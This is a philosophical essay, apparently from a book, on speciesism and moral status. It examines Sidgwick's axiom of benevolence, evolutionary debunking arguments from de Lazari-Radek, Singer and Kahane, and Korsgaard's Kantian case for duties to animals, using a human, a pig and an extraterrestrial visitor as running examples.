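Street could not tell men who had evolved like lions, and who still approved of killing their stepchildren after full reflection, that they were making a mistake. Henry Sidgwick thought that reason could. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874, looked for moral principles as certain as the axioms of mathematics, which would bind him simply as a rational being. He found three:

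- **Justice.** It cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that it would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are different individuals. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must give a reasonable ground for it.
- **Prudence.** Nobody should prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, allowing for differences in certainty.
- **Benevolence.** Each of us ought to regard the good of any other individual as much as our own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

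The axiom of justice is only a weak objection to the farmer who mends Hugh's record player because Hugh is human. The farmer can point to a difference in nature, since Pete is a pig. Sidgwick admitted that this axiom only puts the burden of proof on people who treat others in ways they would complain about if they were treated the same way, whereas the axiom of benevolence requires much more.

### How Sidgwick derives benevolence

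Suppose a woman can have a tooth filled today or suffer a week of toothache next month. Her good on the whole is made up of the good at different moments of her life, and a moment is not less important for coming later. Sidgwick thought we could combine the good of different individuals in the same way, so that each individual's good is part of a larger whole. He then argued:

1. *Equal importance.* The good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to result in one case.
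2. *General aim.* A rational being ought to aim at good generally, so far as it can, and not merely at a part of it.
3. Therefore each of us ought to regard the good of any other individual as much as our own, with the exceptions already given.

The universe does not literally have a point of view, and Bernard Williams later attacked the metaphor. But the argument needs only the two premises. Equal importance compares goods without telling anyone what to do, and general aim turns the comparison into a requirement. The two kinds of species preference conflict with different premises:

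| View | Equal importance | General aim |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benevolence | accepts it | accepts it |
| Absolute species preference | rejects it, because human good matters more from every point of view | can accept it, with extra weight for human good |
| Relative species preference | can accept it | rejects it, because humans may put human good first |
| Egoism | can accept it | rejects it, because each individual should aim only at its own good |

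Jaquet stipulated that Hugh and Pete would gain exactly the same amount, so benevolence doesn't require the farmer to choose Pete. Under benevolence, only the farmer's reason for choosing Hugh is wrong. If the mud would improve Pete's well-being even slightly more than the music would improve Hugh's, and nothing else were at stake, the farmer ought to fill the wallow.

Sidgwick allowed a good deal of favouritism in practice. He thought that people should concern themselves mainly with a limited number of others, usually those closest to them, because this is how they can do the most good. He also thought that ordinary people already accepted something like his axiom, since a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is not right to seek his own happiness at the cost of another human being's greater happiness. But this example involves only humans. Most American adults in the boat experiments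 would save one human over a hundred dogs, so the plain man might hesitate if the greater happiness were a pig's.

### Why animals count, and what is good for them

Sidgwick asked whether utilitarians should consider only human happiness or the happiness of every being that can feel pleasure and pain. He agreed with Bentham and Mill that they should consider every such being, because this best fitted the universality of the utilitarian principle. If the aim is to produce as much happiness as possible, it seems arbitrary to exclude the happiness of a pig.

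This reason depends on treating universal good as happiness, which the axiom of benevolence does not do. The axiom is a formal rule for weighing the good of different individuals, and a separate theory of the good is needed to specify what benefits or harms them. Sidgwick kept the two apart and admitted that utilitarianism needed a further argument to get from "Universal Good" to "Universal Happiness". He appealed to his readers' intuitions and to a comparison of "the ordinary judgments of mankind", but a non-human might question why human judgments should settle the matter.

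The visitor could apply the rule of impartiality perfectly and still have no concern for pigs if it thought that understanding was the only thing worth having. Suppose an afternoon's help could give Hugh 10 units of pleasure and 5 of understanding, or give Pete 12 units of pleasure and no understanding. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good should help Pete. The visitor should help Hugh, however much pleasure Pete would get, even though it gives Hugh no extra weight for being human.

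Darwin's bee could accept the rule too. If she believes that every bee's good consists in serving the hive, she may think a drone's death in autumn is the best thing that can happen to him. She could then give his good as much weight as her own and still kill him. To show that she was wrong, Sidgwick would have to defend his theory of the good as well as his axiom.

### Four tests and an unresolved conflict

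People can find a principle obvious merely because they have heard it all their lives. Sidgwick therefore set four tests for an axiom:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It really is self-evident on reflection.
3. It doesn't conflict with any other truth.
4. There is an adequate consensus of experts in its favour.

Everyday moral rules do badly on these tests. Most people agree that we should keep our promises, but they are less sure about a promise obtained by fraud or one made to someone who has since died. Sidgwick did not find the rule about promises self-evident, but he thought the principle that he should not prefer his own lesser good to another's greater good was as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals.

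"Humans come first" does no better on Sidgwick's tests than the rule about promises. It could mean that human pain counts double or that no amount of animal pain could outweigh it, and experts disagree about both readings. But experts also disagree about benevolence, so Sidgwick's own axiom has trouble with the fourth test, agreement among experts.

Hurka (2014) thinks that Sidgwick's criticism of other moral principles and his defence of his own are both seriously flawed. He argues that many of the flaws come from neglecting what W. D. Ross later called prima facie duties, which hold other things being equal. Cases where keeping a promise seems wrong need not refute a prima facie duty to keep promises, because other considerations may outweigh that duty. A speciesist could say something similar about a duty to put humans first, though that duty would still need support.

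Sidgwick also could not dismiss a rival to benevolence called rational egoism, the view that each person should aim only at their own greatest good. Suppose a nurse could save ten strangers in an epidemic but would probably die. Benevolence requires her to go, while egoism requires her to stay at home. An egoist can say that her happiness is the rational end *for her* without accepting that it is part of universal good. Sidgwick's argument for benevolence cannot persuade her, because it starts from the claim she refuses to make.

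Sidgwick took this reply seriously because he thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental". Each of us is concerned with the quality of our own life in a way that we are not concerned with anyone else's. He thought someone could find benevolence self-evident and still consider it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, and he held both views himself. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

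Sidgwick could have resolved it by showing that doing good always benefits the person who does it. But he conceded that utilitarian duty coincides with self-interest even less often than ordinary morality does, because it requires greater sacrifices. Schultz writes in a review of *The Point of View of the Universe* that Sidgwick devoted much of his life to psychical research, hoping to find evidence for a more rational form of religion.

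In the chapter *Hedonism*, G. E. Moore calls Sidgwick's conclusion that egoism is rational "absurd" and complains that Sidgwick never defines what it means for something to be the rational end "for himself". A defender of relative species preference, who thinks human interests come first *for humans*, must likewise explain what *for humans* means.

That defender also cannot use Sidgwick's best argument for egoism. I feel only my own toothache, so it is easy to see why I might treat my own life as special. But I don't feel another human's toothache any more than I feel a pig's. A consistent egoist in the farmer's position would have no reason to help either Hugh or Pete unless he himself benefited.

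### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's selective argument

Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think that evolution can help resolve this conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), they accept that evolutionary explanations cast doubt on many moral beliefs, but deny that this is true of all moral beliefs. Sidgwick had left room for such an argument. He denied that beliefs are suspect merely because they have causes, but allowed that some ethical beliefs might have causes that tend to produce error.

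Their argument runs as follows:

1. An intuition is less reliable if we can plausibly explain it by a process that does not track the truth.
2. Natural selection plausibly explains why people put themselves and their families first, since those who did so left more descendants.
3. It does not directly explain universal benevolence, because people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would probably have left fewer.
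4. The best explanation of our belief in universal benevolence is that we grasp it by reason.
5. So egoism and other partial principles lose their claim to be self-evident, while benevolence keeps its claim.

The fourth step has to answer Street's objection that a special ability to detect moral truths would be an enormous fluke. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that no special ability is needed, because seeing moral truths may be part of a general ability to reason. Our ancestors needed to reason to solve practical problems. Perhaps that ability could not easily have evolved without also enabling their descendants to do advanced physics and to see moral truths that were of no use to them.

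They borrow an example from Derek Parfit. If I know that an argument is valid and its premises are true, believing the conclusion may help me survive. Believing that I *have a decisive reason* to believe the conclusion doesn't help me any further, yet I can see that I do have such a reason.

In *The point of view of the universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) acknowledge that they are guessing when they say our reasoning abilities evolved as a package. Evolution tends to work piecemeal, and mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, so moral reasoning might well be separate too. They say evidence against the package idea would undermine their argument.

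Evidence that our ability to reason evolved as a package would not prove Lazari-Radek and Singer right. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, points out that it would explain how we could have acquired an ability to grasp moral truths, but not show that we did. If belief in benevolence is a by-product of a generally useful ability to reason, we can explain the belief without assuming it is true.

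### Singer's move to moral realism

This argument belongs to a different theory of ethics from the one Singer started with. He had followed Hare, who was not a moral realist, and had believed that a good life is one in which a being's preferences are satisfied. By 2014 he had given up both views. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend objective reasons for action and cautiously favour Sidgwick's view that pleasure, or desirable consciousness, is the only thing good in itself.

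De Lazari-Radek and Singer emphasise an example of Parfit's. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday, even though it will hurt him as much then as on any other day. If all his reasons depend on his present desires, he is making no mistake. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think he is plainly making one, and that reason can recognise an arbitrary distinction even when nobody's desires conflict with it.

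The change gives Singer an answer to the determined speciesist. Someone passed Hare's test if he sincerely accepted that others could beat him if he were a horse. A realist can say that this person is consistent and still wrong, like the man who ignores Tuesdays. The same applies to a Gorgon who never believed in human equality. But Singer now has to explain how he knows that species is as arbitrary a distinction as Tuesdays, and the evolutionary argument is meant to help with this.

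### Applying the argument to species

We can use the argument against the farmer only if we have a plausible evolutionary explanation of his preference for humans. That preference is harder to explain than parents' love for their children, because natural selection doesn't favor helping one's species as a whole, and neighboring groups of humans were often rivals. Jaquet's appeal to tribalism would explain it, although the fact that some children saved dogs over humans suggests that learning matters too.

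We then have to show that this source does not reliably lead to true beliefs, as Jaquet argued about tribalism. If Jaquet is right, the farmer's intuition gives him little reason to believe that human interests count for more.

Next, equal concern for pigs must not be open to the same objection. Natural selection probably didn't produce it directly, since ancestors who refused to kill boars for food would have eaten less. If we can trace it to reason instead, we can still rely on it, and the farmer should give Pete's good the same weight as Hugh's.

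Each step is plausible, but the argument works only against people who rely on the bare intuition that humans come first. Steinbock gave reasons for human priority, such as our ability to take responsibility for what we do, so explaining where other people's prejudice comes from does not answer her. The conclusion also does not yet establish whether the mud is good for Pete.

### Could any rational being see the axiom?

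De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that rationality is tied to the point of view of the universe and not to rival outlooks such as egoism. If the axiom of benevolence is a truth of reason, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal, much as they would agree about prime numbers. The visitor from another planet and Sidgwick's superior bee could then both see the axiom. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also think that judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it, so the visitor would be at least a little motivated to help Pete.

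But whether the visitor could see the axiom depends partly on how its mind evolved. Even if mathematical and moral reasoning come together in humans, another species might have acquired mathematics without ever acquiring moral reasoning. It could then build a spaceship without having any idea why a stranger's good should concern it. Calling such a creature less than fully rational would make it true by definition that rational beings converge on the axiom, which would not help us predict what the visitor thinks.

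De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading figures from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism to show that careful thinkers agree. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that they agree as closely as it seems. These traditions mostly base beneficence on social roles or on returning good for good, which is very different from the impersonal principle, and many of them also approve of some self-love. The thinkers were also all human, so a common human nature might explain what agreement there is.

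### Kahane on the badness of suffering

De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that universal benevolence is "empty of content" without a theory of well-being. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues that this gap leads to a dilemma. Utilitarians would fill it with the belief that suffering is bad and pleasure is good, but few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Kahane quotes Street, who asks us to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking.

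If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit our belief that we may favour our own children, it also discredits our belief that suffering is bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had seen the problem and answered it briefly. They wrote that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, we cannot favor one theory on the ground that evolution doesn't explain it. This would not show that none of the theories is true, and we could still choose between them on other grounds.

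Kahane agrees that a debunked belief may be true, but points out that we would have no justification for believing it. He compares the situation to that of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because they were brainwashed, they shouldn't go back to arguing about what makes him great.

He adds that some theories of well-being are much harder to explain by evolution than others. For example, it would be hard to explain in this way the belief that the best life consists in ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. So if we kept only the beliefs that evolution could not explain, we might end up as utilitarians who maximised contemplation and gave no weight to suffering. This would badly undermine the argument of *Animal Liberation*. An impartial farmer who held this view would have no reason to fill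 Pete's wallow, because Pete does not contemplate anything.

Kahane looks at several ways of defending the belief that suffering is bad, and argues that a defender of partiality could use them just as well:

- We might say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. Many people would say the same about their duties to their children, and Sidgwick thought that egoism survived reflection.
- We might assume that pain is bad and then explain why evolution led us to believe it, as third-factor replies do. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention Skarsaune's version in a footnote. But a parent could start by assuming that parents owe more to their own children.
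- We might give up realism, so that the origins of our values no longer threaten them. Partial values would then be safe too. Since most people's deepest attitudes are partial, strict impartiality would also be very hard to defend.

Kahane reports that Singer once told him he would be inclined to accept some form of antirealism if realists could not answer the evolutionary argument. Kahane thinks many people would rather give up realism and impartiality than the belief that pain is bad, and suspects that Singer might too.

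Kahane questions whether feeling the pain of a burned hand is enough to show that it is objectively bad, as some readers will think. He argues that we can know through introspection that we are in pain and what the pain is like, but it is much less clear how introspection could reveal the objective truth about value that realists need. Evolution would also have made us believe that the pain was bad whether or not it was.

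His dilemma is a serious problem for De Lazari-Radek and Singer, but they could soften their first step. They give three marks of a highly reliable intuition: it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and no process that fails to track the truth plausibly explains it. An intuition without the third mark is open to only some doubt, so the badness of pain might do well enough on the other two to remain credible. But so might a parent's special duty to a child, which few people have ever questioned. To accept one and reject the other, they would need some reason other than the evolutionary argument.

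The discussion note *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and our Shared Hatred of Pain* also responds to their paper. A shared hatred of pain may not supply the further reason, even if pigs and visitors from other planets share it with us. Natural selection would make almost any creature with a body avoid injury, so agreement between species would have a common cause and would not be the independent agreement that De Lazari-Radek and Singer ask for. Each creature also hates its own pain most directly, so Hugh and Pete could share this attitude without caring about each other at all.

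### Whether benevolence escapes and egoism does not

Kahane grants, for the sake of argument, that benevolence escapes debunking, but Andes (2019) does not grant this in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that moral judgements usually begin as quick emotional reactions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. On such a theory, belief in universal benevolence might begin with ordinary sympathy, which evolution can explain, and philosophers might only later describe it as a truth of reason.

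This would not explain why anyone extends their sympathy to every sentient being. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that reason leads people to do so. But Darwin's view implies that a species without sympathy might have nothing for reason to extend.

Andes puts more weight on another objection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that we can recognise some truths simply by reflecting on them. Andes argues that, if so, the evolutionary history of a principle is irrelevant, whether the principle is egoism or benevolence. On his view, evolution debunks both or neither, so Sidgwick's conflict between them remains.

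Crisp introduced an online discussion of the 2012 paper when it came out, and returned to the paper in December 2025. He agrees that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as benevolence can. Natural selection should favour people who care about their relatives and somewhat more about themselves, rather than strict egoists, who see no reason to help their own children unless it benefits them. And even if self-interest helps people survive, so does arithmetic, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason.

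Crisp also defends concern for relatives. Sidgwick claimed that it is "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends equally on us. Crisp finds this remarkable and suspects the vast majority of rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a strong feeling that something is right does not make it right. Crisp accepts this but thinks it also applies to benevolence.

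Even so, Crisp has moved towards their conclusion. In 2006 he defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, but he now has doubts about its egoist half. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that, between two acts that involve exactly the same injustice, there is a reason to choose the one that produces more happiness. When he imagines that either he or an innocent stranger must do worse, with nothing else at stake, he is less confident that he has a reason to favour himself.

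Crisp explains the difference by imagining two distant planets. On one, rational beings sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, they are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whether a life is their own. Crisp finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. He adds that egoism depends on a self that lasts through time, and he has become more sympathetic to the Buddhist view that there are only passing moments of consciousness. If that view is right, we can still say that a world with less suffering is better, but it is harder to say whose suffering a person should care about most.

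Crisp's doubts about identity could extend to relative species preference. A human who favours humans because they are *our* kind also relies on a fact about who he is, rather than on a difference in value. These doubts apply less to absolute species preference, because it claims that human good is worth more. Its defender can accept that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness, but add that other things are not equal when one of the beings is human.

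Crisp does not think he is entitled to be sure of any of this. Philosophers as careful and well informed as he is disagree with him, so he suspends judgement, although his own views still seem true to him. He would like moral philosophers to pause the debate between their theories and study how moral knowledge is possible and why people disagree. His caution resembles Sidgwick's fourth test, which requires a consensus of experts. If a visitor from another planet reasoned as well as we do and rejected the axiom of benevolence, we would have to count its disagreement too.

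## Kant's rational beings and Korsgaard's animals

Sidgwick's axiom could guide the visitor from another planet only if the visitor saw that it was true. Immanuel Kant, writing almost a century earlier, did not think morality depended on such an insight. He argued that any being that acts for reasons, wherever it lives, commits itself to the moral law by making choices.

Kant therefore tried to state the moral law without relying on facts about humans. In a passage from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that appears in *Kant e o A Priori*, he wrote that ethics needs anthropology only "for its application to human beings". The same law may apply differently to beings with a different nature. Kant later imagined rational beings on another planet who could only think aloud, even in their sleep. They would hardly need a rule against lying, because they could not hide a lie,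 but they would still have to respect one another.

### Inhabitants of other planets

Kant believed in extraterrestrials. According to *Kant's wager* (2016), he wrote that he "might well bet everything" he had on some of the visible planets being inhabited. In 1755 he had ranked their inhabitants, with humans in the middle. In a passage reprinted in First Things' *Kantian SciFi*, he wrote that minds became quicker and clearer the farther their planet lay from the Sun.

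In his late *Anthropology*, Kant remarks that we cannot think of any suitable form for a rational being except the human one. But David Clark points out in *Kant's Aliens* that Kant blamed this on our limited imagination, so the remark does not mean he thought rational beings had to be human.

Kant's ethics does not imply that the inhabitants of Saturn matter more than we do, even if they think much better. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Christine Korsgaard (2012) explains that by rationality Kant meant the ability to reflect on our reasons for believing or doing something and decide whether they are good ones, which is different from intelligence. Hugh can do this, even if slowly. A Gorgon who finds our physics trivial can do it faster, but that gives the Gorgon no higher standing.

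### Why the visitor must respect Hugh

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "humanity" is misleading, because Kant used it for the capacity to choose ends rationally, as Birch (2019) notes in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*. The visitor from another planet has humanity in this sense.

Suppose the visitor decides to collect pebbles. Pebbles have no value that reason could discover just by inspecting them, so if the project is worth pursuing, its worth must have something to do with the visitor. By treating its own choice as enough to make the project worthwhile, the visitor treats itself as an end in itself. Hugh does the same when he puts on Chopin and, in Kant's words, does so "on just the same rational ground". If the visitor claims this standing because it is rational, it cannot consistently deny Hugh the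 same standing.

Species plays no part in the argument. The visitor must not force or trick Hugh into giving up his record player, and has some duty to help him pursue his ends, because he is a rational being. Hugh owes the visitor the same. Birch concludes that Kant was not a speciesist. Much like a personist, Kant put humans above the other animals on Earth only because he assumed that none of them was rational.

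Korsgaard is a leading Kantian constructivist, which means she asks what an agent must already accept in order to choose anything at all. She does not think the argument depends on rational beings having a special worth that exists independently of anyone's choices. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, she argues that such worth would not explain why we should respect their decisions, since people might cherish a prince as a sacred object and never let him do anything he chose. She also agrees with Kant that we have no way of detecting such worth.

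The philosopher David Hume thought that if rational creatures lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. He reasoned that justice is useful only among beings of roughly equal power. The Gorgons could make the same argument about us. Korsgaard objects that if a small group of people got hold of a weapon that could destroy cities, Hume's argument would free them from any duty of justice to everyone else. On Kant's view, neither that group nor the Gorgons gain any moral privileges by being stronger.

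### Kant on animals and on humans who cannot reason

Kant's best-known formula tells us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. It works well for acts that depend on a convention. If everyone who needed fuel falsely promised to repay it, nobody would accept such promises, so the visitor could not will this practice and expect it to work. But beating a pig with a stick would still hurt it if everyone did the same, so the formula does not rule this out in the same way. Andrew Chignell (2020), in a review of *Fellow Creatures*, reports that Korsgaard recognises this weakness in cases involving animals. Animals' protection therefore depends on whether they are ends in themselves.

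Kant thought animals were not ends in themselves. In an essay on the beginnings of history, he imagined the first human telling a sheep that nature had given it a pelt for his use, not its own. From then on, Kant wrote, humans no longer regarded animals as fellow creatures.

Kant still wanted people to treat animals well. He thought they should not kill for sport or perform painful experiments out of mere curiosity, and that they should give old working animals a comfortable retirement. But in a lecture quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, he called these "merely indirect duties towards humanity". On this view, the farmer who beats Pete wrongs himself, because cruelty weakens the sympathy that helps him treat other people well.

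Birch objects that this makes our duties depend on human psychology. Someone incapable of empathy cannot lose it by torturing a dog, and so seems to do nothing wrong. The visitor poses the same problem if it respects Hugh purely on principle and has never felt sympathy for pigs. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, adds that Kant's explanation undermines itself. If pigs resemble humans enough for us to be cruel to them, whatever makes cruelty to humans objectionable should make cruelty to pigs objectionable too.

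Babies are also a difficulty because they cannot reflect on reasons. Taken strictly, Kant's argument gives a baby no more standing than a horse. Korsgaard answers that infancy is a stage in a being's life, not a kind of being, and that moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life. Similarly, a person with dementia, unlike a pig, is a being who should function rationally but cannot.

This answer works well for a baby who will grow up and for someone who reasoned for seventy years before becoming ill. It is less convincing for a human who never becomes rational, because no stage of that life includes the capacity on which the answer relies. Stanley Benn judged such a person by the human average, but Korsgaard does not, since a blind eye would be defective even if most eyes were blind. But calling the person defective requires saying what humans are meant to do, and it is unclear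 why falling short of that should give someone a rational being's standing. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, asks why standing could not be a matter of degree, since children acquire rights and duties gradually.

In *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals*, Jeff Sebo argues that Kant's view fails to protect even ordinary adults properly. If rational agency is what we must respect, an ordinary adult like Hugh has only indirect standing, and it is hard to see why his headache should matter except when it stops him from choosing and acting. Sebo thinks a Kantian can protect human vulnerability only by protecting other sentient animals too.

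### Importance and the creatures it depends on

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard tries to do this from within Kant's theory. She begins with the idea that value is "tethered". As her précis explains, anything good must be good for someone, and anything important must be important to someone. Chopin is good for Hugh and mud is good for Pete, but there is no point of view from which we could rank Hugh and Pete themselves.

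If Korsgaard is right, absolute species preference does not even make sense. Its defender might object that pigs miss out on the music and science humans enjoy. Korsgaard replies that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, so Pete's life is no worse for lacking Chopin, which he could not enjoy. She also denies that humans are superior because they act morally and pigs do not, since moral standards do not apply to pigs.

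Tethered value also conflicts with Sidgwick's argument, because Korsgaard denies that we can add up the goods of different creatures as parts of a larger whole. If the vet treated the two horses, she would spare each of them 30 units of pain, but she would not prevent a pain of 60 units, because nobody would have felt such a pain. She could still insist that both horses matter, but she would need another way to choose between them and the stable hand.

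This part of Korsgaard's argument doesn't rule out a relative preference for one's own species. A human could agree that nothing is important absolutely and still say that humans are especially important *to humans*, which is roughly what Bernard Williams thought. To show that the farmer owes Pete anything, Korsgaard has to explain how what is good for Pete could give someone else a reason to act.

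### From a vegetable garden to an end in itself

Korsgaard finds the explanation in what we take for granted when we pursue ordinary ends. Her argument is roughly this:

1. Rational agents cannot pursue an end unless they take it to be good, and this implies that others have some reason to promote it too.
2. Most of our ends are good only for us, because we want or need them.
3. We pursue them anyway and expect others not to interfere without an important reason. We thus treat what is good for us as good absolutely, meaning good from everyone's point of view.
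4. Our only ground for doing so is that we are beings for whom things can be good or bad.
5. Other animals are such beings too, so we are committed to treating what is good for them as good absolutely.

Korsgaard departs from Kant in the fourth claim. He thought our ground was that we are rational. She tests this with someone who decides to grow vegetables. By deciding, the gardener makes a kind of law for herself. She must weed the garden next month even if she does not feel like it, and buy pads now to protect her knees. When she does these things, she respects her own choice. But she could not have been respecting that choice when she made it, because it did not exist yet. Her only reason then for thinking the garden worth having was that it would be good for her.

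Korsgaard therefore separates two senses of "end in itself" that Kant had treated as one. A neighbour treats the gardener as an end in the active sense when he keeps off her land because her choice to plant there obligates him to. He treats her as an end in the passive sense when he gives weight to what is good or bad for her, whether or not she has chosen anything. Pete makes no laws for anyone, so he cannot be an end in the active sense. But he can be one in the passive sense, which requires only that things can go well or badly for him.

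Kant also excluded Pete because he thought we owe duties only to beings who can bind us by their will. If the farmer promises to meet Hugh for lunch, he gives Hugh the sole right to hold him to the promise or release him from it. Pete can neither hold such a right nor give it up. Korsgaard replies that even Hugh can bind the farmer only because the farmer's own will already commits him to respecting Hugh. If his will also commits him to caring about every creature that has a good, the resulting law can protect Pete even though Pete had no part in making it.

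Korsgaard thinks this rules out eating animals and experimenting on them, but allows keeping pets if we can make that compatible with their good. Birch finds this position unstable. Korsgaard accepts neutering a cat that is otherwise well cared for, so he asks why we could not also give a pig a good life and then slaughter it. She can answer from her theory of the good, which identifies a creature's good with its own functioning and so with life itself. On that view, slaughter differs from neutering because it ends all of the animal's good rather than removing part of it.

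### Does what is good for me concern anyone else?

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, argues that the third step rests on a confusion between two ways in which everyone might recognise something as good. The visitor can see why Hugh plays Chopin and agree that anyone in Hugh's position, with his ears and tastes, would have reason to do the same. But the visitor is not in that position, and nothing in the argument so far gives it a reason to mend Hugh's record player.

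Godfrey-Smith imagines two people who each want to take the other's poorly guarded belongings. Each can see that the other's plan makes sense, but neither wants to help. In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, Samuel Kahn recalls a joke Kant himself told, in which King Francis I agrees completely with his brother Charles because they both want Milan.

Korsgaard would not count theft as absolutely good. She says that the fact that others are ends limits what we can make good by choosing it. But Godfrey-Smith's thieves do not yet accept that others are ends, and the argument was supposed to give them a reason to accept it.

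Kahn defends Korsgaard's first premise against this attack. He says that our expectation that others won't interfere holds only if other things are equal. He also says that Godfrey-Smith might have failed to notice what his own choices commit him to, just as someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without seeing everything that follows from them. That is possible, but in arithmetic we can show the person a proof, and Korsgaard needs to give the thieves something equivalent.

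She has tried to provide one in other books, where she argues that reasons are public, so that a genuine reason for one person has some force for everyone. In the 2012 paper, Korsgaard sets that dispute aside and addresses readers who already believe humans have claims on one another. This makes the argument stronger against the farmer, who would admit that a stranger's toothache gives him some reason to help. But it has the same limitation as Singer's appeal to consistency when addressed to a visitor who admits no such reason.

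### Valuing ourselves as animals

Readers who accept that all people have claims on one another could still deny that animals have claims on us. Chignell suggests that I might treat my good as good absolutely because it is *mine*. The equivalent conclusion about an animal like Pete would be that Pete ought to treat his own good as good absolutely, which he cannot do. But this objection also blocks the move from my good to that of another person like Hugh, so a Kantian who wants to keep duties to other people cannot rely on it.

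Chignell's other suggestion is more promising. On a constructivist view, a good becomes absolute only when someone treats it as absolute, and only rational beings can do that. Perhaps a creature must be able to confer value to have moral standing, and having a good is not enough. This view is close to Kant's original position and faces the same problem about babies.

Birch makes a similar point by distinguishing what we *can* value from what we *must* value to act rationally. Korsgaard says that food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for us as animals. Birch replies that a strict Kantian could value them only because hunger and pain interfere with reasoning. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but many people, including Kant, have seen no good in it and were still able to act. Birch also doubts that rational agents must see their ends as good at all, since someone can think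 that eating a cake is bad and eat it anyway.

Korsgaard argues that anyone who claimed to value their animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being would be lying or deceiving themselves. Kahn reports that she asks us to imagine we are about to permanently lose our ability to reason, and can decide now whether anyone will torture us afterwards. She thinks nobody could sincerely say that it didn't matter.

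Kahn disagrees, partly because of how his students respond to a similar case, in which someone wipes their brain clean and then tortures them. Few think they should be afraid. This is weak evidence against Korsgaard, because the students may think that the victim would no longer be *them* without thinking that the victim's pain would not matter. Kahn also observes that people care about what happens to their corpses without valuing corpses in general. But a corpse feels nothing, whereas the torture would hurt the victim as much as it would have before the wipe, and that seems to be why we object to it.

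Kahn has a better objection, based on Korsgaard's earlier work. Korsgaard had argued that things are good only because rational beings choose them, and that we must therefore value the power of rational choice wherever we find it. If reason is the source of all value, our animal interests get their value from it too, and Pete's interests have no such source. Kahn notes that Korsgaard traces value to sentient beings instead in *Fellow Creatures*. This lets her include Pete, but she can no longer use the earlier argument in its original form.

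Korsgaard's case is therefore strongest for people who mind pain for its own sake, which is nearly everyone. Suppose a man takes an aspirin simply because his head hurts, and would think the pain mattered no less on a day when he had no reasoning to do. He has little excuse for ignoring a pig's pain on the ground that pigs do not reason. But Birch is right that someone could be an agent without minding pain for its own sake.

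Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street would expect this, since they deny that agency alone determines what anyone must value. When Darwin's bee flies out in bad weather to gather nectar, she treats the hive's need as a reason. If asked why that need mattered, she might say that the hive was important even though she herself was not.

Korsgaard holds in *Valuing Our Humanity* that people necessarily value themselves, and that they reveal this whenever they let what is important to them determine their ends. On this view, the bee also values herself, even if she denies it. But relying on one's own judgement is not obviously the same as valuing oneself. A sailor relies on her compass to reach port without thinking that the compass matters for its own sake. The bee could regard her mind the same way, as a useful means of finding out what the hive needs.

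### An agent with no feelings

If Korsgaard's argument works, even a man without empathy is committed to giving Pete's pain some weight, because he takes his own toothache as a reason to see a dentist. The same is true of the visitor, however strange its body, provided that things can feel good or bad to it.

The argument is weaker when applied to Vulcans, the logical aliens of *Star Trek*. Birch mentions them as agents who can act rationally while valuing only the reasoning part of themselves. Such a Vulcan might treat an injury only as an obstacle to thought. It would have to respect Hugh, who also reasons, but could deny that it was committed to anything about Pete.

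An agent that felt nothing would be an even harder case. Korsgaard says that riding the brakes is bad for a car, but ultimately bad for the people who use it, because the car has no point of view of its own. If the unfeeling agent were like the car, nothing would be good or bad *for it*, so it could not begin from its own good as the gardener does. It could still follow the argument and understand why Hugh, who minds his own pain, should give weight to Pete's, but it would not have the same reason to do so itself.

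Korsgaard might deny that a system without any experience could be an agent. In her précis, she says that final goods, the ends of action, came into the world when animals evolved. Such a system might then carry out other people's purposes but have none of its own. A more traditional Kantian could reply that reason is enough to set ends, and that an agent that chooses its ends and reflects on them is bound by the moral law whether or not it has a body.

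If the traditional Kantian is right, the unfeeling agent would have to respect Hugh's choices. If Hugh had chosen to protect Pete, the agent would leave Pete alone, but it would owe this to Hugh, so its duty regarding Pete would be indirect, as it was for Kant. It would help Hugh get to a dentist because he had decided to go, not because his tooth hurt. A teething baby has not decided anything, so the agent would have no reason to ease the baby's pain unless Korsgaard's argument about the subject of a whole life, or a similar argument, could provide one.

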